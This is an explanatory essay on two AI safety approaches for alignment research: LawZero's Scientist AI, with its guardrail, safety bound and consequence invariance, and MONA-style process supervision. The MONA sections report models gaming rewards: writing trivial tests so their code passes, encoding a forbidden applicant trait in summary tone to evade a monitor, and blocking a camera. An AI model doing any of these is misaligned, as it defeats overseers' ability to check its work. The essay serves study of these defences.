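When harm is rare, the rule responds to how many times more likely an answer makes it. That suits catastrophes, for which a tripling from a very low base may deserve attention. The rule gives an odd result in the bottom row, where the guardrail releases an answer that adds ten percentage points of risk. Designers could lower α or add a separate limit on the absolute increase. They also have to limit how close a probability can get to 0 or 1, to keep the log-odds finite, and a coarse limit would prevent the guardrail from detecting the change in the third row.

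A question about whether the honesty method will work on a larger model should pass easily, but one about which training data would teach a model to lie without being caught might not, even though someone studying deception could have a good reason to ask it. The rule is also cautious only if withholding an answer is safer than giving it. That seems true for most research questions, because the team can wait or investigate in another way.

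### What researchers would use it for

In the simplest use, the team asks for the probability that each of its five candidate methods will work and tries the most promising ones first. It has to phrase each question as a statement with a definite truth value, so it can't ask "is this a good method?" The team can include last night's scores in x without waiting for LawZero to retrain the Predictor.

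People would still have to write the code, run the experiment and judge whether the explanation given with the probability is convincing. In principle, Q could help write the code. Bengio and colleagues show how to recover an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities by asking how likely each possible continuation of a text is. They haven't tested whether a Predictor trained by current methods would do this well.

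Generating hypotheses requires a way to propose statements and a way to rate them. LawZero describes the combination as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The generator can propose any hypothesis, however inventive. On the deception project, it might propose that the model now lies less only because it refuses more questions, and the estimator would rate that explanation against the others. The 2026 design also allows a scaffold to consult an untrusted agent and use the Predictor as a guardrail on that agent.

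For choosing experiments without an agent, as the 2025 paper proposes, Bayesian statistics has a standard method, which is to pick the experiment that should reduce uncertainty most. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and an experiment's expected information gain about X is

gain = entropy of the result − expected entropy of the result if X were known.

Suppose X still has a probability of 0.75. Repeating the MASK test would give a gain of zero, because the test should succeed with probability 0.9 whether or not the method works more widely. The team could instead test the model in long simulated conversations, where success has a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false. The gain would then be 0.21 bits, about a quarter of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty that remain about X.

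This is a better rule for the team than asking which experiment will score highest, because it favours the test most likely to expose a reward hack. It could still favour an expensive or dangerous experiment, so people have to weigh the cost and risk.

The most ambitious use of Scientist AI is to help build AI systems more capable than itself. Bengio and colleagues consider it especially dangerous to use agents for this, since an agent with its own goals could shape its successor to serve them. Before training a new model, a team with a working Predictor could ask how likely a proposed method is to produce a model that deceives its testers. Such questions would be among the hardest to answer from existing data, because nobody has yet trained the systems in question. An honest Predictor might often return a probability near 50%. Learning that the outcome is uncertain would be useful before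 a large training run, but it wouldn't tell the team how to proceed.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. It named the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among its first donors. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported initial funding of $30 million and a staff of just over a dozen researchers. The Logic also gives US$30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, from November 2026, gives $40 million, which roughly matches if the Canadian magazine meant Canadian dollars.

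At the launch, Bengio said LawZero would first demonstrate the method with open-source models, then use the results to persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. He thought that scale was necessary because, according to TRT World, he wanted the guardrail to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

In August LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, with scientific research and drug discovery among the intended uses. In February 2026 Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In July NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

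Canada and Germany made the largest commitment on 16 September 2026, when they announced up to CAD 300 million. LawZero (2026) plans to spend it on researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the full sum as secured, but the figure in LawZero's announcement is a maximum, so the total could be lower.

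The governments made this commitment before LawZero had published a demonstration of the complete method. LawZero's research page lists papers but no prototype or released model. One of the papers reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers masked part of its internal activity or added random noise to it, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same kind of masking in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognise that it is being trained. The results are useful evidence about the problem LawZero wants to avoid, but the experiments didn't test a Predictor.

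As of November 2026, LawZero appears not to have announced a working prototype of Scientist AI or a date for one. The open problems in the 2026 paper include testing contextualisation in practice and finding an efficient way to approximate the posterior. LawZero could probably produce a prototype sooner by fine-tuning an existing language model, but that model would already have been trained on the raw text that the 2026 design is meant to exclude.

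## Does the safety argument for Scientist AI hold?

Even if LawZero trains the Predictor towards an honest target, training might leave it with a hidden tendency to steer events. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this is very unlikely, and they prove an upper bound on its probability. The proof is short and sound, but the argument depends almost entirely on two quantities that nobody has measured.

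The argument has five steps:

1. Training is consequence-invariant, which means that it never favours a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.
2. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, because the guardrail checks each answer before release.
3. Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare before training, even among Predictors of similar accuracy.
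4. Training has no signal that points towards these Predictors, so it doesn't make them much more common.
5. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

"Dangerous" has an exact meaning here. The designers name a harmful event, H, and ask how much the system would raise its log-odds over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers:

a(Q) = log-odds of P_n(H | release Q's answers through the guardrail) − log-odds of P_n(H | release nothing)

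A Predictor Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers choose. A_safe applies to all answers together, unlike the guardrail's threshold, α, which applies to one answer. Both probabilities come from P_n, the ideal posterior, so the definition covers only harm that is foreseeable from the available evidence.

### The safety bound

A Predictor's loss measures how far its answers are from P_n. The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow ranges of loss, called loss bands, so that those in the same band are about equally accurate. Without the bands, the comparison would include random neural networks, which are harmless mainly because they are incompetent. Their harmlessness isn't evidence that a trained network is safe.

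Some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous before training starts. R_shell is the largest of these fractions:

R_shell = the maximum, over all bands B, of P(dangerous | B) at initialisation

Training may then favour the dangerous members of a band by accident. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger their share can become. In words, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the worst starting share multiplied by the worst increase. In symbols, if Q_t is the Predictor after t steps of training, Theorem 5.26 states that

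P(Q_t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If one Predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof averages the dangerous share over the bands, weighting each band by the probability that training ends there. The share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so the average can't be higher. The bound holds at every training step, which addresses the worry that training might pass through dangerous Predictors before reaching an honest one.

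The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. With a finite number of bands, some finite value always works, but it could be so large that the bound is useless. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the upper bound on the probability is 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

The safety argument also includes a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If Q matched P_n exactly, the deployed system would be as safe as the ideal posterior with the same guardrail. This result requires no assumption about C_bad, but no real system achieves an exact match.

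LawZero claims in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The limit result is the clearest support for this claim, because as Q gets closer to P_n, it becomes more accurate and has less room for coordinated errors. The claim is harder to accept for the whole system, because a guardrail makes the system safer by withholding answers, some of which would have been accurate and useful.

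### Single errors and coordinated errors

Suppose that somebody on the deception project proposes a plan that would produce a model able to fool its testers. The plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger at ten particular reviews. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all ten is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages in each user's conversations. With the same error rate, the probability of all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume the errors are independent.

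Independence makes an enormous difference, however. Suppose that one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that causes all ten errors, and that the rest still make errors independently. With c for the share that has the flaw, the calculation becomes

c + (1 − c) × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

That is a hundred trillion times the earlier figure. But the error rate on each question rises only from 1% to about 1.0001%, so testers who checked the questions one at a time would see no difference.

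The risk also depends on how many different sets of errors would cause the harm. If any ten errors among 1,000 reviews would cause it, independent errors are enough to make the harm likely, because the average Predictor makes ten.

| Errors needed for the harm | How errors are related | Share of Predictors that make them |
|---|---|---|
| One particular error | Not applicable | 1 in 100 |
| Ten particular errors | Independent | 1 in 10²⁰ |
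| Ten particular errors | One Predictor in a million has a flaw that causes all ten | About 1 in a million |
| Any ten or more among 1,000 | Independent | About 54% |

An appendix to the paper has terms for both complications. It bounds the dangerous share of a band by

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The term dΨ measures how rare each pattern is, and d is roughly the number of questions that the Predictor can answer. K_μ allows for a starting distribution that happens to favour dangerous Predictors, and K allows for training that favours them. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to dominate, because the Predictor answers an astronomical number of questions and any one harm depends on relatively few of them.

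They also say dΨ could collapse if the harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, which are changes to a Predictor that barely affect its loss. Dangerous Predictors could then be common even in a band of accurate ones. An error on a rarely asked question is a plausible example, since it adds little to the average loss.

The design therefore requires training to give a minimum weight to safety-relevant questions, including every question whose answer could change the probability of H. The number of such questions is manageable for a chatbot guardrail with a narrow H, but for an assistant whose answers influence which AI systems people build, they could include most of what researchers ask.

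Neural networks also reuse internal features across related questions, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent. A Predictor with an oversimplified concept of deception could miss the same danger in all ten reviews, even if it has no goals. Bengio and colleagues count such a systematic misunderstanding as dangerous if it leads to H. They argue that the Predictor's mistaken answer to a question would usually conflict with its answers to paraphrases of that question and to questions about its implications, and that training penalises such conflicts. This should expose misunderstandings that produce conflicts, but it might miss one that affects all of these answers in the same way.

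### Knowledge that the Predictor doesn't report

A more worrying shared cause would be a goal-seeking process hidden in the network's weights. It could answer almost all questions well and understate risks only when that served its goal.

This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it has learned internally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the standard example of a model that predicts what cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, an accurate prediction of their images no longer reveals what is happening in the room. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes Scientist AI as an attempt to let people ask directly, in ordinary language, what the model believes to be true.

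The Explainer is the main defence, because a false reassurance would need a chain of consistent claims to support it. Bengio and colleagues concede that this works only for knowledge the model can put into words. For the rest, they reply that a hidden process would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and that Predictors with such patterns are rare. That rarity is already in dispute, so the reply adds no independent support.

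*Conditioning Predictive Models* offers one independent reason for optimism. Prediction is a simple objective, so a trained model may be more likely to learn it than a complicated goal about the world. If so, hidden goal-seekers should be less common among Predictors than among systems trained to act, though the paper doesn't estimate how much less common.

### Keeping consequences out of training

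LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses a football example to explain the danger of rewarding forecasts for coming true. A Brazilian player at the World Cup could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game to make his forecast correct. Consequence invariance is meant to ensure that training never rewards a Predictor for influencing events to match its forecasts.

The formal definition uses shuffles of possible futures. A permitted shuffle, σ, rearranges what happens later but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Write σQ for the Predictor obtained by applying the same shuffle to Q's questions. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if

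J(Q) = J(σQ) for every permitted σ.

If J gave Q a better score for bringing about one of two equally likely futures, swapping the two futures would change the score and break the rule. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior, P_n, has the corresponding property. They also require training to have this property, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly lack it.

In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A mirror image of this world is equally probable, so an invariant Predictor must push in mirrored ways at mirrored positions such as 5 and −5. This means it can't steer the number towards 3 from both sides. It can still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

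The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has and whether the Predictor's questions can express them. The paper does not analyse either point, and it does not fully explain how the formal property relates to the simpler rule against using consequences as a training signal. It also states that the property is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

Following the rule could be harder than stating it, because it applies to the choice between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, as well as to the training algorithm. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions, lends each to a research team for a month and keeps the one whose team made the most progress. Suppose also that one version in 1,000 steers its users and that such a version always wins. The chance that the laboratory keeps a steering version is then

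1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%,

about 20 times the original 0.1%. Nobody wrote a reward for steering, but keeping the version that performed best in use had the same effect. Further rounds could increase the chance again.

The paper rules this out by allowing developers to compare checkpoints only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset. The rule also forbids a laboratory from discarding versions after accidents and keeping those with clean records, which looks responsible but is also selection by consequences. Some of the versions it keeps might be safer, and others might be better at causing harm that nobody traces back to them.

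Developers may use the record of an accident only as evidence in a later training run. Most software companies would not accept such a slow and indirect response, especially if their customers could see which version worked best. Consequence invariance therefore requires continuing restraint from the organisation that trains the Predictor, which the mathematics can't guarantee.

### What critics of the earlier design objected to

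The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* approves of the 2025 proposal's three-part account of agency but argues that the plan as a whole can't work. One of its objections is that a useful model must learn from human data, and a model that does so can play a malicious character.

LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to reproduce that behaviour. LawZero's answer is contextualisation, which relabels what people wrote as a record of who wrote it. The finding is evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that relabelling the text solves it. The paper has no finished algorithm for the relabelling, and it allows for rare errors.

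Even a rare error could create a serious danger that the safety bound would not capture. Suppose the software wrongly records "this monitor catches all sabotage" as a fact. P_n then assigns the claim probability 1, and a Predictor that agrees with P_n gets a perfect score. The guardrail would approve plans that rely on the monitor, and the Predictor would still count as safe under the theorem, because the theorem uses P_n to measure danger.

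A Predictor also has to model malicious people to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling a schemer is different from being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden schemer, an honest Predictor would raise its estimate of harm and the guardrail would become more cautious. This reply is persuasive for P_n, and for Q to the extent that Q matches P_n on questions about harm.

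The post's other main objection is that no amount of passive data can identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions. Its author argues that reinforcement learning is what lets an AI act and learn from the results. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on this would be a "knowledge indexing AI", not a scientist.

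The objection is right about purely observational data, but the deception project's records include experiments in which researchers changed the training method and measured what happened. A Predictor could learn about causes from those experiments, though it would still need someone to run any new ones.

The 2026 design leaves that work to people or to the scaffold. If another trained component chooses which database to search or which program to run, it should be rewarded for improving the Predictor's fit and never for its effects on the world. The safety argument would no longer cover the Predictor if the Predictor itself were trained through interaction and feedback. The post's author expects LawZero to stay behind laboratories that let their systems explore freely, and nothing in the paper shows otherwise.

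### When the answers shape the next AI system

The same critic warns that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The safety bound wouldn't cover that agent, because it excludes agents that people build with the Predictor's help. It also excludes honest mistakes and misuse, and it covers only a single Predictor, not several that interact.

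LawZero states these limits openly, but it also expects Scientist AI to speed up AI safety research, where much of what could go wrong falls into the excluded categories. LawZero is also already working on agentic extensions.

The second premise, that serious harm requires many errors or extremely large ones, is especially doubtful here. Before a large training run, a team might ask whether its method will produce a model that deceives its testers, and rely on that one answer. If the Predictor has a 1% chance of giving a confident and false "no", the team faces a 1% risk of being misled. One error is enough, so there are no further probabilities to multiply the risk down to 10⁻²⁰. If misleading evidence leads P_n to the same false answer, the theorem counts the outcome as an honest mistake.

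Nor does the theorem offer any assurance that the guardrail would refuse a team member who wanted to misuse an accurate Predictor.

If the team uses good advice to train an agent with outcome-based reinforcement learning, that agent has none of the Predictor's protections. If the next system is another Predictor, the team might naturally choose the candidate that the current Predictor predicts would do the least harm after release. That would undermine the argument that the new Predictor is safe, because the rule against selection covers predicted consequences as well as observed ones.

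Small risks can also accumulate over a long project. Suppose the guardrail uses the illustrative threshold of 0.5, and 20 answers each raise the log-odds of a catastrophe by 0.4. The guardrail releases all 20. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 8, and a risk of one in a million becomes about 0.3%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that even the ideal posterior could exceed A_safe in this way, so the safety argument depends on the assumption that it doesn't. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

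Other safeguards would help with several of these problems. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system in which partially independent controls supplement its assessments. Independence matters because the Predictor also runs its own guardrail, so the same flaw could produce a bad answer and approve its release. A separate check that failed for unrelated reasons and missed only one in ten of the remaining bad answers would cut the risk tenfold. A second Predictor trained on the same data would probably help less, since it could share the flaw.

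### Proposed tests and results so far

Bengio and colleagues propose challenging the claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them into narrow bands of loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor because the search might have missed them.

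The low-loss bands are the hardest to check. R_shell describes Predictors before training, and a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate, so researchers can't just generate a million random networks and count the dangerous ones among those that perform well. The paper suggests adapting methods that statistical physicists use to estimate how common rare states are.

Another test concerns C_bad. Training adjusts a network using quantities such as gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Researchers could use a harmless stand-in for danger and check whether these quantities distinguish dangerous Predictors from safe ones with similar losses. If they do, training might be concentrating on dangerous Predictors by accident.

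The toy calculation suggests a further experiment to measure whether errors about harm cluster. In an artificial world with a few dozen facts, researchers could calculate P_n exactly, train thousands of small Predictors, and check whether two or three errors about harm occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A reassuring result might not carry over to a large system, but strong clustering in a simple one would be a serious warning.

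LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from any test of the bound. Its research page lists one experimental paper, the study of disturbed internal activity, which doesn't measure R_shell or C_bad. But the page is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 safety paper.

Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. A demonstration could show how often the guardrail catches ordinary harmful actions, but it would show much less about rare shared flaws, because a Predictor with such a flaw could perform as well as one without it until the relevant questions came up.

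## Supervising research steps instead of results

Developers can apply process supervision to the language models they already have, whereas Scientist AI requires a new kind of system. The assistant can still plan, write code and run experiments, but training rewards sound steps instead of results.

### Process and outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the idea while building Elicit, an AI research assistant, at the research organisation Ought. They contrasted outcome-based training with a process-based system, which divides a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly.

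One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could not learn from a thousand earlier launches, so they trusted the telescope because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it. Literature review works similarly. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a careful reader defines the question precisely, searches for papers, excludes studies that cover the wrong population or have a high risk of bias, and combines what remains. Another reader can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

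Ought listed alignment research among the tasks for which outcome data is hard or impossible to get. For example, researchers can't check whether today's training methods will keep a far more capable model honest, so they can't use the answer as a reward. Ought also argued that training a system without outcome measures gives it no incentive to game them.

*Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes the workflow that Ought used for Elicit, in which people inspect the steps of a task and improve the weak ones. In one test on questions about research papers, a version that answered from the single most relevant paragraph got 38% right. A better way of selecting text raised this to 55%, and adding worked examples to the answering step raised it to 69%.

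Even so, Ought thought developers would find it hard to keep supervising steps. A team that tracks one overall metric can nearly always raise it by training all the components together, but the components then no longer do the separate jobs people gave them. Computer vision and language processing had both moved to this kind of joint training.

### Does feedback on steps train better models?

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports a case in which supervising steps also gave better results. The researchers trained two graders to rank solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one on whether the final answer was right and the other on feedback on each step. A language model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and each grader picked the one it ranked highest. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution more often, and its lead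 grew with the number of solutions.

OpenAI said that supervising steps had a "negative alignment tax" because it was both safer and more accurate than supervising results, but added that nobody knew how far this finding would extend beyond mathematics. A research decision, such as which benchmark to trust, is harder to mark than a line of algebra, which is either right or wrong.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cast doubt on whether step feedback has any large inherent advantage. They consider a task with H steps in which each step has a true reward and the outcome, R, is the sum of those rewards. Someone with enough supermarket receipts could work out the price of each item from the totals alone. In the same way, a learner can estimate the reward function r̂ that best explains the recorded outcomes:

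r̂ = the r that minimises the sum, over all records, of (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²

The learner can then give these estimates to any algorithm that expects feedback on steps. Up to a constant, the error in judging a new way of acting is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C is large if the records seldom cover the situations that the new way of acting would lead to. With good coverage, outcome supervision needs at most a polynomial factor (a fixed power of H) more data than process supervision. Earlier analyses had allowed for an exponential factor.

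A polynomial factor can still be large. Going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies H by 5, so keeping the same guarantee takes 5³ = 125 times as many records. This is an upper bound, and the real requirement may be much smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap between the two methods that grows as H / log H, which is compatible with the earlier theorem. By that estimate, process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for a 20-step chain and 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step chain.

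Good coverage is also hard to get in research, because the most valuable experiments are often unlike any on record. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that have to explore for themselves, which is closer to the situation of an assistant that chooses new experiments. It identifies problems that are easy with feedback on every step but not with a final score alone.

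These results concern how much data a learner needs, and they assume that the outcome measures what people want. On the deception project, a learner that inferred the reward for each step from MASK scores would assign a high reward to training on imitations of the benchmark's questions. The safety argument for supervising steps has to rest on something other than data efficiency.

### Why step scores alone don't stop reward hacking

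Suppose an overseer on the deception project scores each proposal before anyone runs it, and the benchmark supplies a second reward afterwards.

| Proposal | Overseer's score | Later benchmark reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on conversations in which speakers stick to the facts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Train on disguised imitations of the benchmark's questions | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it strengthens the second proposal even though the overseer preferred the first. Further training might also teach the assistant to describe the imitations more attractively and so receive the overseer's 0.6 as well as the benchmark's 0.8. The step scores would then make the reward hack harder to notice.

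Step scores can cause trouble even without a benchmark. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a language model trained by crediting each step with the sum of the later scores. The scorer gave high marks to steps that looked like thinking, so the model learned to produce nothing else and stopped solving the problems. Crediting each step with the lowest later score instead prevented this, because extra high-scoring steps no longer increased the credit.

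### How MONA changes the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed *MONA*, or Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training ignores later rewards and credits an action only with what it earns immediately. The approval comes from an overseer who looks ahead and judges whether the action will be useful later.

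Write s_i for the situation at step i and a_i for the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …].

E is an average over what might happen next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. MONA trains the agent to maximise

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

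The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. The formula has no term for what actually happens later. Developers can implement this with existing software by splitting each recorded attempt into one-step episodes and adding the approval to each step's reward.

With the figures in the table, MONA reinforces the honest proposal because 0.6 is higher than 0.4. It does not credit the decision to propose the imitations with the benchmark's 0.8.

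The overseer could score proposals by their expected information gain in bits, as a team choosing experiments with Scientist AI might. With the figures from that example and no immediate reward for a proposal, the two totals are

- repeat the MASK test: 0 + 0 = 0;
- test long conversations: 0 + 0.21 = 0.21.

The team then runs the conversation test. The assistant's reward for proposing it stays at 0.21 whether the model turns out to be honest or lies as much as before. The assistant can still read the result and use it in its next proposal.

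The same rule has to cover the later steps. If the assistant also prepares the training data, and the immediate reward for that step is the benchmark score, it can slip in the imitations and collect the reward in a single step. The overseer would instead have to score the data on how well they match the approved proposal.

All this oversight happens in training, so it can be slow. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an approval could take as much effort as an entire research project.

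### What the incentive theorem establishes

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety benefit as Theorem 3.1. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to the situations it affects, and from those situations to rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of action.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they run only through the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An assistant on the deception project would therefore gain nothing in training by proposing a weak test this week to make its scores look better next month. It would still gain by making a proposal sound more informative than it is, because one of the remaining paths runs through the overseer's approval.

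The theorem is about the behavior that training rewards, which may differ from the behavior a model learns. A model could keep habits from pretraining, or a step that sets up a reward hack could happen to look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, but they think an agent stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than an agent searching for one.

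MONA also falls short of the consequence invariance that LawZero wants for its Predictor. The immediate reward may depend on what an action did, and the approval depends on how a proposal affects its reader.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks, each designed to allow a particular multi-step hack. Within each task, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

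In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. This resembles research in which an assistant helps define how people will measure its work. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

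After about 500 training steps, the ordinary method had produced a model that cheated. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, always with a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The code passed these tests, which were correct, but would have failed on any list that needed sorting. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the cheating model but did better on tests that neither model had seen.

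The second task simulated loan decisions. The model first summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers did not want it to use one personal characteristic of the applicant, and an automated monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. They constructed the data so that the applicant's finances pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and the forbidden characteristic did so every time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the best average reward without the characteristic was

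0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Models trained the ordinary way scored above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to convey the characteristic through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for one group. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in the application, these models' rewards fell sharply. The MONA models scored about 0.4, and the change made almost no difference to their rewards. The researchers ran each method five times.

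The researchers also discovered that in one experiment they had mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward and so rewarded the model for mentioning the characteristic. The ordinary model still left it out and signalled it through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training. A team that monitors an assistant's written reasoning should therefore be careful about trusting that reasoning when the monitor finds no problems, even if nobody trained the assistant against the monitor.

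The third task allowed longer sequences of moves. An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent earned 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per move, so it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account, which let them study the range between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

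With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it learned to cheat by blocking the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon still gave good performance without cheating. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and training with MONA stopped the cheating.

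The experiments are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the hacks it is meant to remove, but weaker evidence about research assistants. The two language-model tasks had only two steps, and the approval in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. An overseer in alignment research has no such policy.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection weakens as the approval comes to depend on real results. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming it, from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the deception project, they might look like this:

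| How the overseer judges a proposed experiment | Protection against multi-step hacks |
|---|---|
| She asks whether it would help her if she finished the project herself | Strongest, but it excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the assistant carries on | Strong |
| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Weaker, because forecasters may foresee that a hack will score well |
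| She finishes the project herself, perhaps in a simulation, and checks the score | Weak if the proposal can nudge her into completing a hack |
| She lets the AI finish it in a simulation and checks the score | Little |
| She lets the AI finish it for real and checks the score | None, since this recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method, but researchers would often be tempted to use one further down the table. Chen and colleagues' training runs are short, so a team could easily try every proposal and approve those that raised the benchmark score. The approvals would then predict the benchmark score very well, and the assistant would again earn more reward by proposing imitations of the benchmark's questions.

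Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in the loan task. They based each summary's approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the forbidden characteristic affected decisions again, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

Automatic methods for producing step scores have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues prove that an ideal step reward is the action's "advantage", or how much better the expected outcome is after that action than after a typical one. Developers can estimate it by running many attempts to the end, without paying anyone to grade the steps. This makes sense if the outcome is right, but it passes information about outcomes back to each step, so MONA excludes it.

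Human overseers would also let some of this information through. After seeing several hundred results, an overseer might, without noticing, start to favour whatever tends to raise the score. The team could reduce this effect by having people who haven't seen the scores judge some of the proposals.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) first confirmed the original contrast from data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full neural-network training. Heath then replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval.

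| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, from the released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the bottom row is not very reassuring, because the agent failed at the task most of the time, and an agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to manage the longer sequence that the hack requires. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the pilot settings had a single run. Heath acknowledges that longer training could lead to either competence or renewed cheating. The pilot doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer can teach a skill without also rewarding the hack.

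### Ideas that an overseer can't recognise

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that leading players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In alignment research, the equivalent might be a training method that sounds pointless but works extremely well. The assistant might still come across this method, but training would not make the assistant more likely to propose it.

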